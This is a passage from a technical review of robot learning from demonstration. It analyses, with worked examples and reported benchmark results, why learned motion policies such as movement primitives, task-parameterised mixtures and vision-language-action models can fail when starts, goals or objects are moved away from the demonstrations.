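A small example shows how this happens. Let $x$ be the hand's horizontal distance from the goal and $z$ its height above the goal, both in centimetres. The table is 5 cm below the goal. Suppose the learned rule is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=-z-0.8x.$$

The term $-0.8x$ pulls the hand down while it is still to one side, perhaps because the teacher liked to come in low. For $V$ we can use the squared distance to the goal, $V=x^2+z^2$. Its rate of change is

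$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2\,(x^2+0.8xz+z^2) = -2\left[(x+0.4z)^2+0.84z^2\right],$$

which is negative everywhere except at the goal. The hand therefore gets closer to the goal at every moment, from every start.

Solving the equations gives the path:

$$x(t)=x_0e^{-t}, \qquad z(t)=(z_0-0.8x_0t)\,e^{-t}.$$

If the hand starts to the right of the goal ($x_0>0$) and above it, the lowest point of the path is

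$$z_{\min}=-0.8x_0\,\exp\!\left(-1-\frac{z_0}{0.8x_0}\right).$$

From (20, 20), the hand dips to −1.7 cm and clears the table by 3.3 cm. If the demonstrations started near there, the dip would look harmless. From (60, 20), the same formula gives a lowest point of −11.6 cm, which is below the table. The hand reaches table height 33 cm to the side of the goal. By then its distance to the goal has fallen from 63 cm to 33 cm without rising, so a monitor that tracked only this distance would report steady progress until the collision.

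If the motion starts at a height of 20 cm, it clears the table only when it starts within about 35 cm to the right of the goal. If it starts 60 cm to the right, it would have to start at a height of about 61 cm to clear the table. The rule converges equally well in all these cases.

The example also shows why reproduction error can't detect the problem. Suppose a second rule is identical for $x$ up to 20 cm but omits the $-0.8x$ term beyond that. Both rules reproduce a demonstration from (20, 20) with zero error, so the demonstration gives no reason to prefer either, and both always reduce the distance to the goal. From (60, 20), however, the second rule's path dips to only −3.9 cm and misses the table.

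Contraction, a stronger form of stability in which paths converge towards one another wherever they start, would not help. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, notes that contraction typically does not deal with explicit limits on where the robot may be. The rule in the example is contracting, but its path from (60, 20) still goes through the table, even as it gets steadily closer to the safe path from (20, 20).

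### Constraining the path as well as the end point

To prove that a motion avoids an obstacle, engineers use a barrier function $B$. It must be zero or negative at every permitted start, positive inside the obstacle, and never increase along the motion where it is close to zero. A motion that starts where $B$ is negative therefore cannot enter the obstacle. In the table example, no barrier function exists for a set of starts that includes (60, 20), because the motion from there hits the table. Engineers would have to change the motion or exclude that start.

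Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, change the motion during training. They train neural networks for the velocity rule, the Lyapunov function and the barrier function together, and keep adding training points where the conditions fail until they find no more. The resulting motions can avoid an obstacle even when the demonstrations pass through it. In tests with drawn shapes, five demonstrations were enough for two-dimensional shapes, but a three-dimensional shape needed ten.

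The method needs a formula for each obstacle, and the obstacles must stay still. It guarantees, with at least 99% confidence, that at least 99% of points in the workspace satisfy the conditions. On a table one metre square, the remaining 1% could be a 10 cm by 10 cm patch beside an obstacle. A large share of paths might pass through that patch, so the share of safe paths could be below 99%. The earlier *Learning Barrier-Certified Polynomial Dynamical Systems for Obstacle Avoidance with Robots* (2024) uses polynomials instead of neural networks. According to Binny and colleagues, it gives absolute guarantees, but it produced no usable result when the demonstrations were unsafe.

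Another option is to keep the learned rule unchanged and correct its output while the arm moves. *Learning Complex Motion Plans using Neural ODEs with Safety and Stability Guarantees* (Nawaz, Li and colleagues, 2023) solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a correction that satisfies both a Lyapunov condition and a barrier condition. The two conditions can conflict, for instance when every step towards the goal is also a step towards an obstacle. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (Liu, Wang and Manchester, 2026) points out that a system can have a Lyapunov function and a barrier function without having a pair whose conditions can both be met at once.

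Liu and colleagues use geometry to avoid the conflict. They learn a smooth, reversible map that deforms the safe region into a ball. A straight line between two points in a ball never leaves it, so the method can map that line back to real space as a path for the robot. This works for any start and goal in the safe region without retraining. But a ball has no holes, so in two dimensions the method can't yet handle an obstacle with free space all around it. The map's quality is also limited by the sample of safe and unsafe points used to train it. Liu and colleagues tested the method only in a simulated two-dimensional corridor.

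In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) divide the hand's possible positions and velocities into a grid of cells instead of using Lyapunov and barrier functions. For each cell and each allowed acceleration, their software computes every cell the hand could reach next under a bounded disturbance. It then finds the cells from which some sequence of accelerations always reaches the goal without touching an obstacle. In the version for fixed obstacles, the software checks ten times a second whether the learned motion would stay within those cells, and substitutes a safe acceleration if it would not.

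In 300 simulated trials on a robot arm, this supervisor had no collisions and succeeded 95.67% of the time. The correction method of Nawaz and colleagues succeeded 65.67% of the time and collided in 18% of trials, or about a quarter of the 217 trials that contained an obstacle. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to their method, because Kumar and colleagues kept its published settings and allowed it to relax the barrier condition when the optimisation problem had no solution. Allowing this relaxation removes the method's safety guarantee. On a real arm, the supervisor also steered around a moving virtual obstacle.

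The supervisor's guarantee depends on several clearly stated assumptions. The model of the obstacles has to match the real room, the safety margin has to cover the hand and its tool, and the arm has to produce the requested acceleration to within a stated error. If obstacles move, the software must recompute its safe cells at least as fast as the room changes. If it finds no safe cells, it may run the uncertified motion anyway. The grid describes only the hand, so it doesn't rule out a collision with the elbow. Some of the 13 failed trials ended because a joint reached its limit.

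Most of these requirements would be easy to meet for the benchmark's reaching task, since a ruler is enough to measure the height of a table. Carrying a cup of coffee would be harder, because the safe regions in these experiments describe the hand's position and sometimes its speed, but not its tilt. An arm could stay inside such a region all the way to the goal and still spill the coffee.

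## Movement goals shifted away from the demonstrations

The Sawyer benchmark mainly varied the arm's starting position, but moving the goal exposes other faults. These are easiest to see in the dynamic movement primitive, the spring-based model used for the latte art, because we can calculate exactly how it responds to a new goal.

### A small change of goal, a large change of path

Hoffmann, Pastor and colleagues (2009), in *Biologically-inspired dynamical systems for movement generation*, give the primitive's original form for motion along one axis:

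$$\tau\dot v = K(g-x)-Dv+(g-x_0)\,f(s), \qquad \tau\dot x = v.$$

Here $x$ is the hand's position, $x_0$ its start and $g$ its goal. The constants $K$, $D$ and $\tau$ set the spring's stiffness, the damping and the duration, and $f$ is the learned push. The push depends on a phase $s$ that falls from 1 towards 0 during the motion. It fades as $s$ falls, so the spring then brings the hand to the goal.

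The factor $(g-x_0)$ enlarges the push when the goal is farther away. To see the effect, let $u=(x-x_0)/(g-x_0)$ be the hand's displacement as a fraction of the distance from start to goal. Dividing the equation by $(g-x_0)$ gives

$$\tau^2\ddot u = K(1-u)-D\tau\dot u+f(s).$$

The equation no longer contains the goal, so if the hand starts at rest, $u(t)$ is the same for every goal. The displacement from the start is then exactly $(g-x_0)\,u(t)$.

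This scaling suits a plain reach, but it works badly when a motion starts and ends at nearly the same height. Suppose a teacher lifts a cup over a vase and sets it down on a tray 2 cm above the start, with the hand peaking 20 cm above the start. The peak is ten times the height difference, and the equation keeps that ratio for every goal. With a tray 4 cm above the start, the hand rises to 40 cm, and its vertical speed and acceleration double. With a goal 2 cm below the start, the arc turns upside down, and the planned path goes 20 cm below the start, through the table. If the goal is level with the start, the hand doesn't rise at all. A separate copy of the equation still moves it sideways, so it hits the vase.

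All three new goals lie within 4 cm of the demonstrated one, so a check based on distance from the demonstrations would probably pass them. A 1 cm camera error in the tray's height would change the peak by 10 cm. Movements that start and end at about the same height are also ordinary. Pastor and colleagues give the example of placing an object on a table, in a paper included in Ude and Asfour (2009), *Scientific publication on goal-directed action synthesis*.

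The result even depends on how an engineer orients the coordinate axes, because the motion is scaled separately along each axis. If the axes are tilted so that the start and goal lie on one of them, the difference between them along the other axis is zero and the arc disappears.

### What the reformulation repairs

Hoffmann and colleagues replace the equation with

$$\tau\dot v = K(g-x)-Dv-K(g-x_0)\,s+K f(s).$$

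The goal no longer multiplies the learned push. At the start of the movement, where $s=1$ and $x=x_0$, the new term $-K(g-x_0)s$ cancels the spring's pull, so the hand does not jerk towards a distant goal.

The equation is linear in $g$, so moving the goal by $\Delta$ adds $\Delta\,h(t)$ to the path, where $h$ solves

$$\tau^2\ddot h + D\tau\dot h + Kh = K(1-s).$$

With the usual damping, $D=2\sqrt K$, $h$ rises from 0 towards 1 without overshooting. No point of the path therefore moves farther than the goal does. For the lift over the vase, this gives narrow limits on the peak:

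| Height of goal above start | Farthest height, original equation | Peak height, reformulated equation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 40 cm | 20 to 22 cm |
| 2 cm (demonstrated) | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 0 cm | no vertical motion | 18 to 20 cm |
| −2 cm | −20 cm | 16 to 20 cm |

Rotating the axes also leaves the reformulated motion unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues taught a real arm a single cup-placing motion, and the arm adapted when they moved the target, even mid-motion.

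### What it leaves open

The new equation does not account for obstacles. A separate avoidance term steers the hand away from obstacles at known positions. In the same experiments, the arm hit a stationary obstacle when the researchers switched this term off. They prove that the hand still reaches its goal with the term on when obstacles are stationary, but they do not prove that it avoids them.

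The arc may also be too low for the new goal. Suppose the tray from the example moves up 40 cm, to a shelf 42 cm above the start. If $h$ is 0.5 when the demonstrated motion peaks, the hand is at $20+0.5\times40=40$ cm at that moment, 2 cm below the shelf. In the demonstration, it was 18 cm above the tray at that point. The hand could hit the edge of the shelf on its way in.

The value of $h$ at that moment depends on $K$ and on how fast $s$ decays, both of which an engineer chooses. In *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives*, Ginesi, Sansonetto and Fiorini (2019) learned a curve with two different decay rates and then moved the goal. The paths to the new goal differed considerably, so a setting that seems harmless near the demonstration can strongly affect the motion away from it.

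Their repair rotates the demonstrated path until it points from the new start to the new goal, then stretches it to the new distance. With this repair, the two decay rates gave overlapping paths. The stretch depends on the whole distance between start and goal rather than on each axis, so it avoids the tenfold amplification. If the cup travels 40 cm sideways and 2 cm up, raising the goal another 2 cm changes the total distance by less than half a percent. The repair fails when the start and goal coincide, because there is no direction to rotate or length to stretch.

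Rotating and stretching the path can also create hazards. Suppose the hand moves in a vertical plane and peaks 20 cm up, halfway to a goal 40 cm to the right. If the goal is 80 cm away, the peak rises to about 39 cm, where the hand could hit a lamp or an upper shelf. If the goal is 40 cm to the left, the path rotates by 174° and its peak ends up about 18 cm below the start. This is the same upside-down arc as before, but it now takes a large change of goal to produce it.

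*Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2021), a tutorial survey, describes goal adaptation as finding the path closest to the demonstration that has the required end points. The standard primitive uses one measure of closeness, and choosing or learning a better one can reduce the distortion of the demonstrated path. But a path that is close to the demonstration by any such measure can still pass through a vase that has moved.

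A teacher can also give more examples. In another paper that Ude and Asfour included, a simulated arm had 45 example reaches to goals spaced 10 cm apart. When the software adapted a single primitive to new goals inside this area, the hand came within 1 cm of the target, but the joint angles strayed from the intended path by 8.9° on average and up to 22.5°. When the software blended nearby examples instead, the average error fell to 0.24°.

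Blending examples is dangerous when some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, because their average can go straight through it. The paper advises sorting such examples into groups before blending.

### Seeing the motion from each object

A task-parameterised mixture, one of the methods in the Sawyer benchmark, describes the same motion in several coordinate frames. For picking up a cup, one frame gives the hand's position relative to the starting point and another gives it relative to the cup. The model fits a mixture of normal distributions to the motion in each frame.

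When the cup moves, the software moves the cup's frame with it, along with everything the model learned in that frame. It then combines the frames. Zhu, Gienger and Kober (2022), in *Learning Task-Parameterized Skills from Few Demonstrations*, write the combination for one part of the motion as

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_n \hat\Sigma_n^{-1}, \qquad \hat\mu=\hat\Sigma\sum_n \hat\Sigma_n^{-1}\hat\mu_n,$$

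where $\hat\mu_n$ is the position that frame $n$ predicts and $\hat\Sigma_n$ is its covariance. The inverse of a covariance is a precision, so the result is an average weighted by precision. A frame counts for more where the demonstrations agree closely when seen from it.

Suppose that at the moment of grasping, the demonstrated hand was always within about 1 cm of the cup, but its distance from the start averaged 30 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Now put the cup 80 cm from the start. The cup's frame predicts 80 cm with a precision of 1, and the start's frame predicts 30 cm with a precision of 0.01. The combined position is

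$$\frac{1\times80+0.01\times30}{1.01}=79.5\text{ cm},$$

which is half a centimetre short. A model that stored only the average path in the robot's own coordinates would stop at 30 cm. The local frames extrapolate better because a cup in an unfamiliar place still looks familiar from the cup's own viewpoint.

This requires demonstrations that differ. A single demonstration can't show whether the hand was following the cup or travelling a fixed distance from the start. If neither the start frame nor the cup frame rotates, the covariance is the same in both, so their predictions get equal weight. If the cup was 30 cm away in that demonstration, moving it to 80 cm sends the hand to 55 cm, 25 cm short of the cup. Recording the single demonstration more carefully can't fix this.

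Li and Figueroa (2023), in *Task Generalization with Stability Guarantees via Elastic Dynamical System Motion Policies*, show such failures by reducing the number of demonstrations. With four demonstrations, the mixture handled a new start and goal well. With three or two, it still reached the goal, but the hand set off in the opposite direction. With one, it clearly failed. In another example, with new frames farther from the demonstrations, four were again enough and performance declined with each one removed. The backward start could be a hazard even when the task succeeds, because someone may be standing behind the arm.

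### Bending one demonstration to fit

In Li and Figueroa's own method, Elastic-DS, a person or another program specifies the position and direction the motion must have as it leaves its start and enters its goal. The method needs only one demonstration because it doesn't compare several demonstrations to infer which parts of the motion matter.

The software represents the demonstrated path as a chain of normal distributions, like the links of an arm. When the goal moves or turns, the software fixes the first and last links in the required positions and directions, then adjusts the joints between them to preserve the local shape of the path as far as possible. It then fits a stable dynamical system to the new chain. The proof that this system converges has the same limits as the proofs for the stable systems described earlier.

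In four simulated trials with one demonstration, Li and Figueroa moved the goal, and in two they also moved the start. They measured error, in simulation units, as the distance between the planned and required starts plus the distance between the planned and required goals. Elastic-DS had an error of about 0.001 in every trial. Errors ranged from 0.08 to 1.55 for the task-parameterised mixture and from 0.89 to 1.68 for a task-parameterised version of the probabilistic movement primitive. A version based on Gaussian processes started more than 90 degrees away from the required direction in all four trials.

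The comparison favours Elastic-DS because the scores measured the end positions and directions that it imposes as constraints. The other methods also ran with default settings and fewer demonstrations than they need. None of the scores measured the middle of the path, where an obstacle might be.

Using Elastic-DS, a real arm put a book into a shelf and passed through a tunnel after Li and Figueroa had moved the shelf and the tunnel. They show individual runs of these tests instead of success rates. The method controls only the hand's position, so when they rotated the bookshelf, they turned the gripper to match before the motion began.

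### Better weights and artificial demonstrations

Even with enough demonstrations, the start's frame pulls the hand slightly off target, and the pull grows with distance. *Improving Task-Parameterised Movement Learning Generalisation with Frame-Weighted Trajectory Generation* (Sena, Michael and Howard, 2019) reduces this pull by giving each frame an extra weight at each moment. The software estimates the weights from how closely the demonstrations agree in each frame, and adjusts how sharply it favours one frame by checking how well the model reproduces the demonstrations. In the cup example, weights of 0.99 for the cup and 0.01 for the start would shrink the error from 5 mm to about 0.05 mm.

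In the test, 36 novices each taught a robot three times to remove a plant from a tray of 100 and drop it in a bucket. For each of the 108 sets of demonstrations, the software planned a path to each of the 100 plants. Frame weighting lowered the median grasping error by about 30%, from 5.05 to 3.48, although the paper's text appears to attach these figures to the wrong methods. The error compares the planned hand position with the average demonstrated grasp, so it doesn't show how many plants a robot would have picked or knocked over.

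A simulated reaching test went much farther from the demonstrations. The original starts were about 1.5 m from the goal, and the researchers tested starts across a grid 10 m on each side. With frame weighting, the average error at the ends of the path was 0.04 and did not grow with distance. The average error for the ordinary mixture was 1.10.

Sena and colleagues warn that accurate end points so far from the data might lead a novice to trust an unsuitable path. They also note that a generated path has as many points as a demonstration, however long the path is. If the robot steps through the points at the original rate, its hand moves five times as fast along a path five times as long. A long extrapolation could therefore be dangerous even if its shape is perfect.

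Zhu and colleagues try to make up for missing demonstrations with artificial ones. They train a mixture on two real demonstrations, place its frames at random within the limits of the task, and use the model to generate a motion for that placement. They then add this motion to the training data and retrain. They keep the artificial motion if the new model reproduces the real demonstrations better, and otherwise discard it.

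In a test of the method, a robot pulled a short sleeve up a mannequin's arm in five postures. A run succeeded only if the robot reached the shoulder without hitting the mannequin or stretching the cloth, so the success rate accounts for some hazards. A model trained on only two real demonstrations succeeded in one posture. With up to five artificial demonstrations added, the best model succeeded in four, as did a model trained on seven real ones. When the two real demonstrations were more alike, the best result was three. Each posture changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, so the match with seven real demonstrations is only rough evidence.

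The rule for keeping artificial demonstrations relies on reproduction error, which was a poor guide in the Sawyer benchmark and can be one here too. In a simulated task, adding noisy copies of the real demonstrations cut the reproduction error by 9% but raised the error in new situations by 18%. Adding motions generated in new frames cut the reproduction error by 4% and the error in new situations by 12%.

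Artificial demonstrations also can't add information about the world that the real ones left out. Even the model with seven real demonstrations had a failure in which the robot got stuck at the mannequin's elbow. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the path depends on something their two frames don't describe. If so, generating more motions from those frames would not supply the missing information.

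### When a model falls back on its default

The methods so far carry a learned pattern outward. A Gaussian process does the opposite and gradually forgets what it learned. It predicts a value, such as a wrist angle, from the recorded values at similar positions:

$$\mu(x)=k_*^{\top}K^{-1}y.$$

In this formula, $y$ holds the recorded values, $K$ (here a matrix, not a spring constant) contains the similarities between the recorded positions, and $k_*$ contains their similarities to the new position $x$. Far from the data, every entry of $k_*$ approaches zero, and so does the prediction. More generally, the prediction approaches the prior mean, which is the model's prediction without any data.

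Zero may be a dangerous angle. Suppose a wrist must stay at 90° to keep a cup upright, and the model has one noiseless recording and a prior mean of zero. With a similarity that falls off as $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$ and a length scale $\ell$ of 5 cm, the predicted angle at distance $d$ is

$$90^\circ\times\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

At 5 cm, the predicted angle is 55°, which is a tilt of 35°. The cup from the earlier example spills at a tilt of 14°, so it would spill once the hand was 2.9 cm from the recorded position.

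Mészáros, Franzese and Kober (2021) encountered this problem when teaching a robot to grasp objects without stopping, in *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations*. Away from the demonstration, their model would default to zero rotation about every axis and a fully open gripper, so the robot could tilt an object or drop it.

Unlike the spread of the probabilistic movement primitive, which did not depend on the target, a Gaussian process's uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Mészáros and colleagues use that uncertainty in two ways. To choose the gripper's angle and width, the software makes its prediction at the recorded position most similar to the current one, so the gripper keeps a demonstrated setting instead of drifting to the default. To choose the next position, the software adds a pull in the direction in which uncertainty falls fastest, which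 draws the hand back towards the demonstrated path.

After the researchers disturbed the starting position, the robot succeeded in all 20 runs with the pull and in half of them without it. Very far from the data, both the learned motion and the pull fade away and the arm stops, which the researchers consider safer than guessing.

To handle new object positions, the robot used one policy trained relative to the object and another trained relative to the final goal. It was tested with the object moved to 20 places up to about 30 cm to either side. It succeeded in 13 cases, succeeded in three more after a person guided it back to familiar positions, and failed in four. In two of the failures, the object started higher than in the demonstration. The robot picked it up, switched to the policy for the goal, and got stuck pressing against the table because the demonstrated path lay below its current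 position. The rule for the gripper can prevent a bad tilt, but the pull towards familiar positions does not account for obstacles.

### Learning to undo a task

A robot that has seen someone put a new glass into a dish rack might be able to work out how to take it out again. Here, inserting the glass is the forward task and removing it is the inverse task. *Task Parameter Extrapolation via Learning Inverse Tasks from Forward Demonstrations* (Bahar, Dogangun and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on both tasks together, so that matching forward and inverse motions share an internal representation, with an image of the glass as a separate input. After training, the network produces the inverse motion from an image of a glass and part of its forward motion.

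The experiment used six glasses. Three always had demonstrations of both the forward and inverse tasks. The researchers held out one, two or all three of the others, giving the network one forward demonstration of each held-out glass and no inverse ones. On a real arm, the method succeeded in 90 of 108 trials with held-out glasses (83.3%). A multimodal variational autoencoder, another network that learns the two tasks jointly, succeeded in 7 (6.5%).

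The method requires extra demonstrations of the forward task with each new glass, and correctly matched demonstrations of both tasks with other glasses. In a simulated version with other objects, it succeeded in about 88% of trials with matched pairs and about 12% when the researchers paired the same demonstrations at random. Success with the glasses also fell from 96% with one glass held out to 74% with three, as fewer shapes remained in the matched pairs.

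This result is a narrower kind of extrapolation than moving a goal across the room. The glass is new to the inverse task, but the robot must already have learned a similar motion. Bahar and colleagues exclude tasks that can only be reversed with an action nobody demonstrated.

Their comparison also shows that joint-angle error alone can miss important differences between planned motions. The two methods' joint angles differed from human demonstrations by almost the same amount, 9.6° and 10.0°. But the less successful method's error in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was more than four times larger. A common failure was a visible jolt that knocked the glass loose as the robot lifted it from the rack.

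## Camera-driven neural policies when objects are moved

A movement primitive or a task-parameterised mixture receives the position of a cup as a set of numbers, whereas a camera-driven policy has to infer it from images. But if the cup stood in nearly the same place in every demonstration, the policy can match the recordings by learning where the cup usually is, without learning to locate it in the images. When somebody moves the cup, the arm may still reach for the old place.

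### From images to a chunk of actions

Most camera-driven policies learn by behaviour cloning, which trains them to predict the teacher's actions from camera images. The simplest version minimises the squared error. If some demonstrations pass a vase on the left and others on the right, this version can average them into a path that goes through the vase.

A diffusion policy, like the one that poured rice, can avoid this because some of the random numbers it starts from lead to the left path and others to the right. Flow matching is a close relative with a simple training rule. The software mixes random numbers $x_0$ with a recorded action sequence $a$,

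$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau a, \qquad 0<\tau<1,$$

and trains a network to predict $a - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the action, from $x_\tau$, $\tau$ and the camera images. To run the robot, the software draws new random numbers and follows the predicted direction in small steps until $\tau$ reaches 1. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, use ten steps.

A vision-language-action policy starts from a network already trained on images and text, so the robot can follow a written instruction. One widely tested example is π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025. It joins a vision-language model of about 3 billion parameters to a flow-matching network that produces the actions. Users usually fine-tune such a policy by continuing its training on demonstrations of their own task.

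These policies predict actions in chunks. *H-VLA* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares five policies that predict between 16 and 50 actions at a time. The robot doesn't have to carry out the whole chunk. Singh and Kanjilal's policy predicts 20 actions, and the robot performs ten before the policy uses a new camera image. If someone moves the cup during those ten actions, the arm keeps heading for the old position until the next prediction.

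### Moving the object in simulation

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks and 50 demonstrations of each. Its standard test barely moves the objects from their training positions, and many policies succeed in more than 90% of runs. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects farther. The success rates of two policies, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once the target had moved more than 0.2 of the benchmark's units. The newer π0.5 still had some successful runs up to about 0.4 units. Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the test files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so these limits are about 14 cm and 28 cm.

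Zhou and colleagues also observed that, even when an object had been shifted only slightly, the gripper moved towards its original position. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the gripper closed on the empty space where the bottle normally stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the can. Zhou and colleagues describe individual runs but do not count how often each error occurred.

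*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected five of the policies, but success dropped significantly when the target moved. This suggests that the policies could ignore clutter but relied on remembered positions. The arm's starting position mattered even more. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 70.4% when the object layout changed, and to 6.6% when the arm started with different joint angles.

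Those scores are now out of date, especially for new starting positions. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 96.2% success on LIBERO-Plus when the arm's starting position changed, compared with 89.7% for the best competing policy. Its average over all seven kinds of change was 87.8%, about two points above π0.5. However, it concludes that its training method alone does not solve large rearrangements of the scene. *RoboSeed* (2026) reported a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus runs.

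In November 2026, Singh and Kanjilal measured how far an object can move before a policy fails, which an average over many kinds of change doesn't show. They shifted the target in steps of 7 cm along each axis of the table and compared π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO's original demonstrations, with their own much smaller policy, RageVLA. Each reported percentage comes from 200 simulated runs.

| Shift | π0.5, along x | RageVLA, along x | π0.5, along y | RageVLA, along y |
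|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% | 61% | 94% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% | 18.5% | 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% | 7% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% | 0% | 26% |

With shifts of 35 cm, half the runs were impossible for any policy, for example because the object was out of reach or the basket was off the table. In the remaining runs, RageVLA succeeded 83% of the time for shifts along x and 52% for shifts along y, while π0.5 never succeeded.

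It seems likely that π0.5 uses the image to adjust a familiar motion, and that the adjustment becomes unreliable as the shift grows, which would explain the policy's gradual decline. If it only replayed a memorised motion, it would close the gripper 14 cm away from an object that had moved 14 cm, yet it still succeeded in about 60% of those runs.

It did much worse when objects exchanged places, succeeding in 19.5% of runs compared with 96.5% for RageVLA. Swapping objects is also a more dangerous test than moving one to an empty spot, because another object is now where the arm learned to reach.

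### Why one policy follows the object

RageVLA differs from π0.5 in both its training data and its inputs. Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 training motions by rearranging LIBERO's scenes at random. For each part of a demonstration, they kept the hand's motion relative to the relevant object and moved it along with that object:

$$\tilde T_{\text{hand}} = \tilde T_{\text{object}}\,T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{hand}}.$$

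Each $T$ is a position and orientation, and the tilde marks the new scene. A task-parameterised mixture uses the object's frame in the same way, but here the frame is used to produce training data. The software ran every new motion in simulation and kept those that completed the task. A motion that knocked something over but still completed the task would pass this check, so the training data may include unsafe motions.

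The policy also receives a list of objects and their positions, which a separate network extracts from the camera image. To test whether the policy uses this list, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in it while leaving the objects and images unchanged. The success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though every object was in its original LIBERO position, where a memorised motion should have worked.

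This is strong evidence that the policy relies on perceived positions, so an error in perception can send the arm to the wrong object. In simulation, the median position error was under 3 mm. The perception network learned from labels supplied by the simulator, so a real robot would need another source. Because the data and the inputs both changed, the comparison with π0.5 doesn't show how much each contributed.

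A large language model can instead write a program for each task. Singh and Kanjilal cite ASPIRE, a system that works this way. With its strongest model, it almost always succeeds on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and with changed tasks. In one comparison, preparing for each task took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 with the two most successful models.

### Moved objects on real robots

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned five policies on the same 150 demonstrations from a two-armed robot. The tasks were to pick up two bottles, pass a bottle from one hand to the other, and lift a pot. They then put the objects in positions they had excluded from training.

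| Policy | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 50% | 24% |
| π0 | 83% | 31% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| MolmoAct2 | 70% | 36% |
| H-VLA | 93% | 83% |

The H-VLA policy first predicts where the hand should be when the gripper next opens or closes. A second network then generates the motion towards that target. The target could be useful for safety, since software could check whether it lies on the requested object before the arm moves. The path to the target would still need a separate check.

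π0.5 did better in *WLA³* (2026), which tested six real-robot tasks with changes in object placement, lighting and background. π0.5 averaged 66.2%, and the paper's own policy averaged 81.9%. The lighting and background changes may account for some of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results, because a policy can handle them without being able to locate a moved object.

Reinforcement learning can also help a policy handle objects in new positions. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a fine-tuned policy failed all ten attempts to pick up a shuttlecock from a new position, but succeeded in seven of ten after reinforcement learning. The policy without this training also did not reach far enough to firmly grasp a carrot near the edge of the robot's workspace.

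Generalist policies released in 2025 and 2026 can therefore still depend heavily on objects being in familiar positions, at least after fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations. MolmoAct2, released in 2026, lost about half its success in Peng and colleagues' test. These scores don't show how newer models such as π0.7 would perform, and RageVLA and H-VLA show that the dependence is not inevitable.

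When an arm reaches for an object's old position, the failure can be hard to detect because the arm may follow a demonstrated path almost exactly. A measure of distance from the demonstrations that uses only the arm's state would miss the problem, because the difference is in the object's position.

### How small errors grow

Moving an object can make a policy's first prediction wrong. A policy can also start correctly and drift away from the demonstrations as its errors compound.

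Ross and Bagnell gave the classic analysis of this problem in 2010. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on the teacher's path, and that one mistake can spoil every step that follows. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+2+\dots+T)=\frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, about 5 steps are affected in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of affected steps.

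In this analysis, a mistake is any action that differs from the teacher's. That definition works for choosing a chess move, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so a learned action almost never matches the teacher's exactly. Even an error of a thousandth of a degree counts as a mistake, which makes $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and the bound useless.

For a robot arm, it is more informative to ask whether deviations grow or shrink. Suppose the policy adds an error of 0.1 mm at each step, and that the existing deviation is multiplied by $\lambda$ between steps. Starting from zero, the deviation after $n$ steps is

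$$e_n = 0.1\text{ mm}\times\frac{\lambda^n-1}{\lambda-1}.$$

If deviations grow by 3% a step ($\lambda=1.03$), the hand is about 61 mm off course after 100 steps. If it was aiming for the centre of a cup with a 4 cm radius, it would pour the coffee on the table. If deviations shrink by 3% a step ($\lambda=0.97$), the hand is 3.2 mm off course after 100 steps and never more than 3.4 mm off, however long the task lasts. Both policies make the same error per step, so their prediction errors on the demonstrations could be identical.

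More accurate predictions help only a little when deviations grow. If the error per step falls to 0.05 mm, the hand still deviates by 61 mm, after about 123 steps instead of 100. With the original error, the formula gives a deviation of 1.2 metres after 200 steps, although a real arm would hit something or reach a joint limit first.

### When a stable robot can still drift

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that deviations are not guaranteed to shrink even when the robot and the teacher are both stable. They assume that the teacher always gives the same response in the same state, and that this response varies smoothly between states. They also assume that disturbances die away exponentially, both when the teacher controls the robot and when nobody does. The learner has only the teacher's recordings and does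 not know how the robot responds to commands.

Under these conditions, for some tasks, the execution error of any smooth deterministic policy exceeds the smallest achievable error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Adding noise with the same distribution in every state does not help.

The proof uses two possible robots that the learner cannot tell apart using the recordings. Each has a teacher whose corrections keep it stable but would destabilise the other robot. Both robots would be stable if the learner did nothing, but then it would not be imitating the teacher. If the learner imitates the demonstrations well, its corrections must destabilise at least one of the robots, so small errors grow.

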